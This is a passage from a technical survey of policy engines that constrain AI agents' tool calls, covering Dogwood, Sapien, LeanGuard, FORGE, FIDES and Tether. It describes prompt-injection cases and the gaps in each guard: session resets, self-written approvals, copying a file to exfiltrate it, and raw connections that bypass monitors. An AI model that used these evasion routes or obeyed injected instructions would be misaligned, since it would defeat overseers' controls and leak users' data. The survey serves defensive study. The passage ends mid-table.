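The one-use approval rule seems to have the same weakness as the unsafe cap. It has to check for completed transfers rather than requested ones, because the current request is already in the log and would block itself. If an agent sends two transfers together after one approval, the engine could therefore allow both, because neither has completed. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) states that a session can have only one authorisation request at a time, but the engine could still decide on the second transfer before the first has finished. A safer rule would count requests, and refuse a transfer if the transfers requested in the past hour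 outnumbered the approvals.

### What the history costs

A company that uses such rules has to keep a log it can trust. Anyone who runs Dogwood outside AgentCore has to provide trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories. The log is sensitive because it records what the agent's tools received and returned. Evaluation can also take longer as the log grows, which is probably part of the reason for AgentCore's limits. Besides the 24-hour maximum, AWS allows up to 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy.

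AgentCore's history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller can reset every count and total to zero by starting a new session. AWS warns that a limit on calls is not a security control against a determined caller. A customer who closed the chat and opened another might get a new $5,000 limit. Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends the open sessions, so a bank that tightened its cap during a suspicious run would erase the running total. To enforce a cap across sessions, the bank should keep the total in its own database and supply it to the rule, as the shop did with the purchase date.

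The biggest drawback of temporal conditions is that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support them. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. A company can still analyse its ordinary Cedar rules, but once a policy set includes temporal conditions, the solver can't prove what the whole set allows.

AWS's tutorial on temporal policies describes an agent that trades for a private bank's clients and gives a rule for each of the bank's requirements. One requirement caps total trades at $60,000 per session, but the published rule adds up a field from price-lookup requests, so trades never raise the total. Another requires an adviser's approval for any trade above $25,000, but the rule reads the word "approved" from the approval tool's input instead of its output, so an agent that can call the tool itself can write its own approval.

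A third mistake is that the tutorial writes the approval rule, the cap and a rule requiring a recent price as separate `permit`s for the same trading tool. One matching `permit` is enough to allow a trade, so an agent could make a $30,000 trade without approval if it had looked up a price in the previous 30 seconds. The bank could prevent this by putting all the conditions in one `permit`, or by writing each requirement as a `forbid`.

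In plain Cedar, the solver would have exposed the mistake by finding a large trade that the rules allow without an approval, but in Dogwood somebody has to notice it by reading or testing. AWS may be working on the problem. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview service that uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules, but does not mention conditions on history.

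### Describing the whole sequence

Dogwood specifies what must have happened before a single call, while Sapien, a policy engine from Google, describes every sequence of calls that could properly complete a task. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write these sequences as regular expressions, the notation programmers use to search for patterns in text, with tool calls in place of letters. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "any number of times". Two parallel bars mean the agent may interleave two subtasks, as long as it keeps the order within each.

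Order alone isn't enough for a request such as "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent has to list the transactions and then send money, but nobody knows the right recipient or amount until the list arrives. Sapien can store the list in a variable and check the payment against it. The engine then works as follows:

1. At the start, the agent may only list transactions. A request to send money fails.
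2. When the list arrives, the engine stores it and moves to the next state.
3. The agent may now send money, but only to a sender on the list and for an amount that person sent in the past week.
4. After the payment, the sequence is complete, so the engine refuses a second payment.

Sapien tracks this by compiling the expression into a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. When a call fits more than one path through the task, the engine follows all of them until later calls rule some out.

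A fixed order of steps is easier to read in this form than as a separate Dogwood rule for each link. A running total is probably harder, because regular expressions have no arithmetic and one of the added checks would have to compute the sum. Those checks are ordinary Python functions that Sapien evaluates only during the run, so Sapien also lacks the kind of general analysis that Cedar offers.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. A language model wrote a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the engine as without it, within a few percent.

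To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy would permit *any* sequence of calls that carried out the attack. This is a stricter test than the ordinary attack success rate, which also falls when the model ignores injected instructions. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, where the tasks are longer. A plain list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon.

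### An evaluator with a proof

An engine that interprets rules about history can have bugs, for example at the edge of a time window or when two conditions interact. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this risk by writing the rules and engine in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Three operators let a rule refer to earlier events: "previous" (true at the last relevant event), "once" (true at some earlier event) and "since". A rule can limit these to one customer, conversation or record, so that "the previous look at this order" doesn't mean a look at some other order.

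LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation produces no error. Separating requirements from permits would have prevented one of the mistakes in AWS's trading example, because a fresh price could not make up for a missing approval. LeanGuard also records each call before it runs, so the agent can't repeat an operation that is allowed only once while the first attempt is still under way.

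Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of the rules separately, in an existing Lean library for temporal logic. They then prove that the engine's answer matches that definition for every possible history. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so the check adds no time to each call.

This restores only part of what Dogwood gives up. The proof shows that the engine follows the rules correctly, but not that the rules are right, so LeanGuard would still apply a cap that mistakenly added up price look-ups. A team could use Lean to prove a property of its own policy, such as that no large trade ever runs without approval. But somebody would have to find that proof, whereas Cedar's solver works automatically. Sankar and colleagues also note that the guarantee assumes accurate facts about the environment and a monitor that every important call passes through.

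LeanGuard was tested on tau2-bench with five Qwen models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. A model drafted rules from the benchmark's written policies and people corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. Each Qwen model attempted each task once without LeanGuard, once with LeanGuard reporting only that a refused call had not run, and once with it naming the broken rule and giving a hint.

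The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without LeanGuard and none with it. This is expected because the same rules both block the calls and count the violations. A model judge also checked the conversations, more loosely, against the original written policies, and the share it flagged fell from 9.7% to 6.5% with hints. The judge was the largest of the tested models and graded its own conversations too, so these percentages are approximate.

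Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with hints. The difference between no guard and hints was not statistically significant. Four of the five models did better with hints than with bare refusals, but the largest model's success fell from 75.9% to 71.2%.

Across both versions, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, and 411 of them (24%) lacked a required earlier step. Usually the agent had not identified the customer or looked at the record it was trying to change. However, 164 of the 411 broke no rules except two that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, so some of these were probably false blocks.

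The results look stronger on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where the success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents in this test could only read records, so their success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. It stayed the same in the telecom tasks, where legitimate work required no changes. Most of the protection presumably came from withholding permissions, which a stateless rule can also do.

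LeanGuard can also search for a corrected call. For example, an agent that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget might ask for 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, LeanGuard can propose 40 and prove that the policy permits it. In a replay of 252 refusals caused by argument values, it found a permitted correction for 88, in a median of two milliseconds. The live system doesn't use this search yet.

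### Why a monitor can enforce "never" but not "eventually"

Dogwood, Sapien and LeanGuard all decide on each call based on what has happened so far. This limits the rules they can enforce, however expressive their languages are. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Schneider's classic result that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens.

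In one of their examples, software for a self-driving car must validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it to detect moving objects. They write the rule as

□(needs-validation(*x*) ∧ use(*x*) ⇒ ◊⁻ valid(*x*))

where □ means "always" and ◊⁻ means "at some earlier point". If the agent tries to use an estimate that nobody has validated, nothing it does later can repair the violation. The monitor can recognise the problem at that moment, and it can prevent it by refusing the call. A spending cap works in the same way, because the transfer that would exceed the cap is a definite call that the monitor can refuse.

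The rule "after every refund, the agent must eventually send a confirmation email" is what logicians call a liveness property. However long the customer has waited, the agent might still send the email, so the monitor can never report a violation. Adding a deadline solves only part of the problem. If the email must go out within ten minutes, the monitor can detect a missed deadline, but by then the refund has already happened and there is no forbidden call to refuse.

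Li and colleagues judge obligations of this kind when the run ends, which is useful for reporting but too late for prevention. AWS plans for Dogwood to support rules about what must eventually happen, according to InfoQ. In the meantime, a company can often turn the obligation into a precondition, for example by forbidding the agent to close the customer's ticket until it has sent the email. That rule is enforceable because closing the ticket is a call, but it can't force the agent to close the ticket. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien does not intervene when an injected message persuades the agent to abandon its task, because the agent makes no forbidden call.

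## Email rules that depend on what the agent has read

Under the law firm's rule in the previous section, once the agent opens a confidential file, it can't send even an email about lunch. But the firm wants to know whether the file, or a stranger's instructions, influenced the email. FORGE, a system that combines an enforcement point with a policy engine, records these influences so that rules can refer to them. Its designers, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, first called it PCAS in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026).

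In the running example, an agent opens a vendor's document that contains planted instructions. It then opens a sensitive company file and tries to email someone outside the company. The agent is allowed to do each of these things separately, so the danger comes from combining them.

### The event graph

FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in an event graph. An arrow from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second. When the model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the history the model received, because there is no reliable way to tell which ones the model used.

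One event "happens before" another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Leslie Lamport introduced this relation in 1978 to describe networks of computers. It is a partial order, so two events may have no path between them in either direction. According to the graph, neither could then have influenced the other, even if one has an earlier clock time.

Suppose one agent reads the vendor document at 10:00, and a second agent, which has had no contact with the first, emails a customer at 10:01. A rule that only checked a shared log for an earlier read of the document would block the email, even though the graph has no path between the two. If the first agent had sent the second a summary of the document, the graph would have a path from the document through the summary to the email. The second agent's own log would show only a message from another agent.

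The graph is much less precise within a single conversation. Every new message depends on the whole history, so even the email about lunch depends on everything the agent has read. Palumbo and colleagues accept this because an extra arrow can only cause more blocking, whereas a missing one could hide an attack.

### Deriving the refusal

FORGE's rules are in a version of Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The rules for the running example look like this:

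```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, s), Tainted(s).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, s), HasSecret(s).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event. The second rule defines `Tainted` recursively, which lets the engine follow a path of any length. The two rules for secrets work the same way.

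Let v3 be the vendor document, v4 the agent's request for the sensitive file, v5 the file's contents and v6 the email. The engine derives the refusal as follows:

1. The document came from outside, so `UntrustedInput(v3)` holds and v3 is tainted.
2. The agent wrote v4 after reading the document. v4 therefore depends on v3 and is tainted too.
3. v5 is the result of v4, so it inherits the taint. The company has also labelled the file as sensitive, which gives `HasSecret(v5)`.
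4. The email depends on v5, so both `Tainted(v6)` and `HasSecret(v6)` hold.
5. The recipient is outside the company, so `ExternalSend(v6)` holds. All three conditions of the last rule are now true, and the engine derives `Deny(v6)`.

FORGE then blocks the email. If the agent had never opened the vendor document, this rule would not have stopped it from sending the file to the outsider. In effect, the rule relies on the assumption that the user wanted the file sent if no untrusted text could have suggested sending it.

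Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* offers developers advice based on nearly the same three conditions. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. FORGE applies its version to each email, so an agent can have all three properties as long as no single email combines them.

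Cedar can't express the taint rule because it can't follow a path through a graph. Datalog can, and its evaluation still always finishes, but its policies can't be analyzed as thoroughly before deployment. Software can look for contradictory or redundant Datalog rules, but these checks are not always complete for recursive policies. Datalog also has no built-in representation of time, so the temporal rules of the previous section suit spending caps better.

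Palumbo and colleagues tested the email rule in five trials with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The planted text was disguised as a system update and said the head of security had approved sending secret merger plans to an outside auditor. An agent instructed not to leak data sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent tried to send them six times across the trials, and every attempt was blocked.

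The agent also completed a legitimate task in all five trials, but the task was to email a report to a colleague. The rule covers only outside recipients, so the test could not have shown whether it blocks legitimate emails.

### What the guarantee assumes

FORGE guarantees that a call the policy denies will never run. *Securing AI agents*, on the researchers' blog sasylabs, explains that this holds even if the agent is working for an attacker, but the guarantee relies on three assumptions.

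Every action has to pass through the monitor. FORGE wraps the functions that several common agent frameworks use to run tools, along with two Python libraries for web requests. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses these wrappers. The text of a shell command also may not show which data the command moves, a problem covered in the next section.

The recorded facts also have to be true. If nobody labels the vendor document as untrusted, the engine never derives `Tainted(v6)` and the email goes out. An attacker may also be able to forge a fact. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied provenance rules to recorded AgentDojo runs and found that one planted line could defeat a naive check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. For example, if a rule accepts any payee that appears earlier in the record,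 an attacker can get a payee accepted by writing its name into a document the agent will read. They then tied each value to the lookup that produced it, which blocked the tested attack without flagging more legitimate runs. They didn't run any live agents, so an attacker who adapted to the new check might still find a way around it.

Finally, the policy has to match what its author meant. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline rules from tau2-bench into Datalog five times. They also had each Datalog rule described in English, without reference to the original, to expose differences in meaning. The model then revised each policy until all the policy's decisions on a set of recorded conversations matched those of a model judge.

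In 15 trials, five on each of three new tasks, two of the translations succeeded every time, as did a handwritten policy. The worst translation succeeded in 10. Most of the failures came from misreading one rule. The airline accepts certain reasons for cancelling, such as illness, if the customer is relying on travel insurance, but the faulty translations required such a reason for every cancellation, including those that qualified on other grounds.

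The comparison with the judge did not reveal this because the recorded conversations contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge labeled all three as violations. A policy that banned all cancellations would have matched those labels. A team that tests a translated policy on past conversations should therefore include calls that the policy ought to allow.

### Customer service with and without the rules

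For the main customer-service test, Palumbo and colleagues used handwritten policies of several dozen rules each. Three models attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from tau2-bench, trying each task four times with FORGE and four times without. All the agents had the written policy in their instructions. The table gives their success rates on one attempt (pass^1) and on all four (pass^4).

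| Domain | Model | pass^1 without FORGE | pass^1 with FORGE | pass^4 without FORGE | pass^4 with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Airline | Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
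| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Retail | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 87.3% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Retail | Average | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

Refusing calls helps an agent finish its work because many of these tasks fail when the agent makes a change it shouldn't, such as cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify or adding bags nobody asked for. FORGE stops the change and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else. FORGE refused at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those.

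With FORGE, Gemini did slightly worse on single attempts at airline tasks, and its pass^4 fell by eight points. FORGE probably didn't cause this, because it refused calls in only two of Gemini's 50 airline tasks, and the whole fall in pass^4 came from the other 48. By the same reasoning, some of GPT-5.2's large gain is luck. GPT-5.2 passed 14 more airline tasks on all four attempts with FORGE, but FORGE refused nothing in four of them.

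The scores also miss some violations. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before checking who the customer was, which FORGE's retail policy forbids, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. But FORGE enforces only the rules that someone has encoded. The benchmark's written policies require agents to make one tool call at a time. The Datalog policies leave this rule out, and agents running under FORGE broke it in 34% of the airline turns that contained tool calls.

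The median check took less than one millisecond. Airline trials took about 5% longer with FORGE than without it, and retail trials took about the same time.

### Approvals in a system of several agents

MALADE is a system of five agents that assesses whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome, such as whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. One agent looks up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FORGE policy, that agent can look up labels only if it has a supervisor tool's approval from the current session and the user it works for has the right role.

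The researchers asked three questions five times each. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised accesses to the FDA data over the 15 trials. With FORGE they made none. They answered correctly in all 15 trials both with and without it. FORGE raised the average trial's time from 59 to 67 seconds and its cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, mainly because agents had to retry after a refusal.

The refusal message told the agent to keep calling the approval tool until it returned an approval. The experiment therefore shows that agents can recover after skipping a required step, but it doesn't test whether a real supervisor would catch a bad request.

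The order of events matters more in a demonstration with the coding assistant VS Code Copilot Chat. The policy forbids the agent to publish code until a security scan has passed on every recent edit. A scan counts only if the edit comes before it in the event graph, so an earlier scan doesn't cover later edits. The agent writes a search page that would let an attacker run commands on the database. FORGE blocks the agent from publishing the code, the required scan finds the flaw, and the agent fixes it.

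### Checking each argument instead of the whole conversation

The taint rule in the running example blocks an email only if it might leak a secret. Payments and deletions need protection too, but refusing all of them once the agent has read anything untrusted would block a lot of legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo by running two policies on the same engine.

They took the coarser policy from FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft. FIDES labels data by how far the agent can trust it and who may read it. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Two rules follow:

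- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data could have influenced that action.
- It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The finer policy checks the provenance of each argument. Suppose a user asks the agent to read a vendor's web page and email a summary to Alice. The FIDES policy blocks the email because the agent has read untrusted text, but the provenance policy allows it because Alice's address came from the user. If the page contains an instruction to send the summary to someone else, the provenance policy blocks that email because the address came from the page.

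For some actions, a trusted address isn't enough, and the user must also have asked for that kind of effect, such as a deletion. The engine checks this only against the user's original request, so a planted email can't count as consent. In most cases the policy also checks the exact target. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the engine finds the largest file in the file listing and compares it with the file in the call.

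With this check alone, the engine would allow a second deletion, because once the agent deletes the largest file and reads the listing again, a different file is the largest. A further rule therefore blocks the deletion of a file if any listing the agent has seen shows a different file as the largest.

The test used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, each repeated five times. In the results below, every agent received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

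| Defence | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Reminder and a list of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Reminder and FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Reminder and provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two policies stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but agents finished almost twice as many tasks under the provenance policy. They finished even more with the list of permitted tools, which a model draws up from the user's request (a later section covers this approach). An organisation choosing between the list and the provenance policy would have to decide whether cutting successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.9% was worth losing about 11 percentage points of ordinary task success.

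The 33.2% result covers FIDES's rules alone. The complete system can also hide untrusted data from the main model by replacing it with a placeholder. The main model can then pass the placeholder to another tool, or request a summary from a second model that has no tools, without reading the data itself. In Costa and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o, enforcing the policy cut an ordinary agent's success on banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%, while the complete system reached 52.5%. Microsoft has since added FIDES's labels and policy checks to its software for building agents, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

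A planner can also help by taking the policy into account from the start. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a planner that does this and completed more tasks than earlier systems whose planners did not.

### Why the finer policy still loses work

Refusals account for most of the gap in task success between the provenance policy and the reminder alone. The engine refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent recovered in only 36 of those 151. The other 115 make up 24% of the ordinary runs, slightly more than the 21-point gap, though some would probably have failed anyway.

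Some of this loss is hard to avoid. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the account number may appear only in the bill. An attacker who can edit the file can replace that number with another that has the same provenance. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the user or company records would refuse both the real bill and the altered one. The company could add its regular suppliers to those records, but a bill from a new supplier would still need a person's approval.

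Other losses come from errors in tracing where a value came from (its provenance). *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system, PACT, in which a web page may determine the body of an email but not its recipient. When given the correct provenance, PACT made no mistakes in 17 test scenarios. When software had to infer the provenance for 20 real tools, it was right only 77.4% of the time.

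On AgentDojo, PACT blocked every attack on the three strongest models that Fan and colleagues tested, but those models already resisted 89–96% of the attacks without any defence. PACT also reduced task success with one of them, GPT-4o-mini, from 59.8% to 46.4%.

The few attacks that got past FORGE had different causes. Without the reminder, the agent followed an attacker's instruction to book an expensive Paris hotel in three runs. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates but with a price limit, and no rule checked the price. With the reminder, many of the attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful were attempts FORGE had refused. Excluding those leaves 10 successful attacks in 4,745 runs under the provenance policy. In all 10, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, which involved no tool call for FORGE to refuse.

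## Shell commands whose effects the request does not show

The refund and email tools covered so far have arguments that describe what the tool will do. Coding agents do much of their work through the shell, a more general tool that runs whatever programs are named in a text command. The command is the only argument, and its effects can depend on files that the policy engine has never read.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs the project's own cleanup instructions. In one project those instructions delete only the `build` folder, and in another they delete the source code and its revision history. An engine that checks the text of the command gets the same input in both cases.

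*AgentTrust* (2026) presents a tool that checks commands against text patterns. It concedes that an upload command can be "benign or catastrophic" depending on what it sends, and that no pattern can determine which. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that rules restricting a shell command's arguments are "fragile" because there are many ways to write the same request. Claude Code's rules against reading particular files also don't cover a script that opens the files itself. For firm limits, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses that any program can reach.

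But a fixed list of files and addresses can't express a rule whose answer changes as the agent works.

### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor for such rules, developed at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities. In their example, a company's inventory is in a file called `servers.csv`. The agent may use the file locally but must not send it to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent may, however, send GitHub a harmless status report, `report.txt`. It runs three commands:

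1. Upload `report.txt` to GitHub.
2. Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt`.
3. Upload `report.txt` to GitHub.

The first and third commands are identical, but the monitor should allow the first and refuse the third, because the report now contains the inventory.

Cedar evaluates each request alone, so it must either allow both uploads or deny both. Dogwood can check earlier requests for the copy if the agent used a dedicated copying tool, but it needs another rule for each extra copy through a temporary file. FORGE's recursive Datalog rules can follow a chain of any length if the engine already has information about which data each tool moves. Tether runs the command to determine which data it moves.

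### Running a command before deciding on it

Tether handles each command as follows:

1. It places a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but everything it writes or deletes affects only the layer.
2. It runs the command and records its system calls, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open a file, write data or make a connection.
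3. It translates the system calls into abstract actions. There are 11 of these, including reading, copying, uploading and gaining administrator rights.
4. The policy engine checks the actions against the rules and updates a set of sensitivity labels.
5. If the engine allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

The layer is based on `try`, a tool that Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues built to preview what a command will do (*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, 2026). When a command changes a file, the layer stores a new copy that hides the original. When a command deletes a file, the layer stores a marker that makes the file appear gone. Committing the changes means moving the new copies into place and carrying out the deletions.

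Recording system calls works for programs in any language, including scripts the agent has just written. *Agent-Warden* (2026) similarly argues for collecting events from the operating system, because logs kept by the agent's own software can miss what scripts and compiled programs do.

Discarding a layer can't recall data that has already left the machine. Tether therefore holds each outgoing network request in a local proxy, checks the request and everything the command has done so far against the policy, and then forwards or drops it. If a command sends a permitted request and later does something forbidden, Tether can undo the file changes but not the request. Caper, a similar system by Wu and colleagues, avoids this by disabling outside connections during the trial run and reporting any that the command attempts.

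The translation in step 3 is deliberately pessimistic. System calls can show that a program read `a.txt` and then wrote `b.txt`, but not whether anything from the first file ended up in the second, so Tether assumes it did. If the program prints anything, Tether assumes the contents of every file it read have reached the model.

### Following the labels

Every file has a confidentiality label, which is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order. (A separate label records whether the data is trusted.) Write σ(*f*) for the label of file *f*, *T* for the label of the text the model works from, and *a* ⊔ *b* for the stricter of two labels. Leaving aside the labels that folders can have, the main updates are:

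- Reading *f* changes *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*f*).
- Writing the model's own text into *f* changes σ(*f*) to σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*.
- Copying *f* over *g* changes σ(*g*) to σ(*f*).

At the start, the inventory is labeled Sensitive and everything else is labeled Public. In the simplified policy for this example, the agent may upload a file only if it is labeled Public.

| Command | Action that Tether infers | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
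|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

If the agent had copied the inventory to a temporary file and then copied that file over the report, the label would have carried over with each copy, and the same rule would have blocked the upload. The agent could still upload a different report copied from a public template.

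In the example, *T* stays Public because copying a file doesn't show its contents to the model. The full policy that Sistla and colleagues tested also checks *T*, which makes it much stricter once the agent looks at something sensitive. Suppose the agent runs a script that prints the number of rows in the inventory. Tether treats the whole file as having reached the model, so *T* rises to Sensitive, and none of the 11 actions can lower it. The full policy would then refuse every later upload to GitHub, including the harmless report. That is awkward because the user wanted the agent to be able to run local checks and send reports. Sistla and colleagues say they could easily add an action that lowers a label, but their test policy didn't need one.

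### What the proofs establish

The full policy has 24 rules, along with long lists of protected files and permitted hosts. Its authors wrote it in Lean, the language behind LeanGuard, and proved seven properties of it. These hold for every sequence of allowed actions, however long:

- Secret data never reaches the model.
- Once the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't gain administrator rights.
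- It can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- Once it has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, most of those exceptions no longer apply.
- Secret data stays on the local network, and sensitive data can reach only the local network and the application's own services.
- No data goes to a host on the blocklist.
- If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent can contact only those, the local network and the application's services.

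The first property shows how such a proof works. Assume that *T* is at most Sensitive at the start. Only two actions can raise *T*, reading a file and receiving data from the network, and the policy refuses both if the source is Secret. Any source the agent can read is therefore at most Sensitive, and taking the stricter of its label and *T* leaves *T* at most Sensitive. Since no single action can break the property, no sequence of actions can. The full proof must also show that secret data can't reach the model under a lower label, for instance after several copies.

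A language model writes the proofs, and Lean checks every step and rejects mistaken proofs. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the property. Unlike Cedar's solver, this method may end without an answer, but its proofs cover a whole run, not just a single request. It also goes further than LeanGuard's main proof, which covered the engine but not the policy.

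All seven theorems are about abstract actions. If Tether failed to recognise a copy, the report would keep its Public label, and the engine would correctly apply its rules and still let the inventory out. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation from system calls to abstract actions but did not prove it correct. They generated random chains of file operations with known correct labels, wrote a script to carry out each chain using randomly chosen system features, and checked that Tether reached the expected decision and labels. They also instructed Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to defeat the monitor on 10 tasks in a simple mock environment. Gemini's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed the gaps it found. Such tests are good at finding errors but can't show that none remain.

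The theorems also take the starting labels as given. The policy treats a file as Public and trusted unless someone labelled it otherwise, and allows any action that no rule covers. If nobody had labelled `servers.csv`, all seven theorems would still be true, but the upload would go through.

Finally, the guarantee relies on the operating system, the disposable layer, the recorder and the proxy all working correctly, even against an attacker who can choose any command. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try`, which provides the layer, to catch everyday mistakes, and explicitly did not aim to stop programs that deliberately evade it. Tether adds its own recording and network checks, but the proofs don't cover those either.

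### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, a system administration benchmark, and LinuxArena, a benchmark for software engineering in realistic production environments. The agent did only its assigned task in the ordinary runs but also pursued a damaging side task in the harmful ones. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of the 1,590 ordinary runs (4.7%).

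The 100% figure shows that Tether reliably catches the kind of harm its rules can describe, but it isn't a catch rate for attacks in general because of how the researchers selected the runs. They first excluded runs that needed outside services they couldn't imitate, and runs that they couldn't replay from start to finish. From the rest, they kept only runs in which every action ran in the foreground, could be captured, and was of a kind that Tether models. This removed runs that involved background processes or database queries, as well as attacks that break no rule about the movement of data, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit.

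According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs can't be judged without a language model reading the content. Judging by the wording, these are probably percentages of the replayable runs left over after the main evaluation, not of all runs. The paper gives no counts, so these percentages can't be combined with the 344 and 1,590 runs above. Tether could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% by refusing all background processes and database connections. The researchers report no false-block rate for this stricter policy, and an agent whose job was to update a database couldn't work under it.

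Another problem is that the researchers refined the policy on the same benchmarks they used to score it. A language model proposed rules, the researchers tried them on benchmark runs, and they repeated this until the policy had all seven properties without blocking too many ordinary runs. They don't mention setting any runs aside for a final test, so the 4.7% is probably lower than a company would see on new work. The rules were the same for every task, but the researchers set the labels and the lists of permitted files and hosts for each task from its description, without using any information about the harmful side tasks.

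The 74 false blocks had three causes:

| What the agent did | Runs blocked |
|---|---|
| Edited a protected file, for example while installing a package | 50 |
| Read a file marked sensitive or secret, for example while searching every file | 17 |
| Contacted a host that the task had not declared | 7 |

Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag the edits and the undeclared hosts, since the tasks hadn't asked for them, and suggest that a later version could ask the user instead. That seems reasonable, although a user who asked for a package would presumably want it installed. The other 17 are harder to fix, because a search opens every file it looks through and system calls don't show whether anyone used the files' contents.

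Replaying old runs also can't show how much work the refusals would prevent. A live agent might have found another way to finish, as agents often did under FORGE, or it might have given up.

Even a low false-block rate can mean that most blocks are false alarms, because attacks are rare in practice. If one run in 1,000 were harmful and the benchmark rates held, Tether would block all 100 harmful runs out of 100,000, but also about 4,700 ordinary ones. About 98% of the blocked runs would be false alarms.

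### Comparison with a model judge

In Claude Code's Auto Mode, a language model decides whether commands may run. Sistla and colleagues tested an open-source implementation of it, using Claude Sonnet 5, on the same runs. They tried it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy, labels and host lists added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Ordinary runs blocked | Ordinary runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Ordinary runs blocked, LinuxArena |
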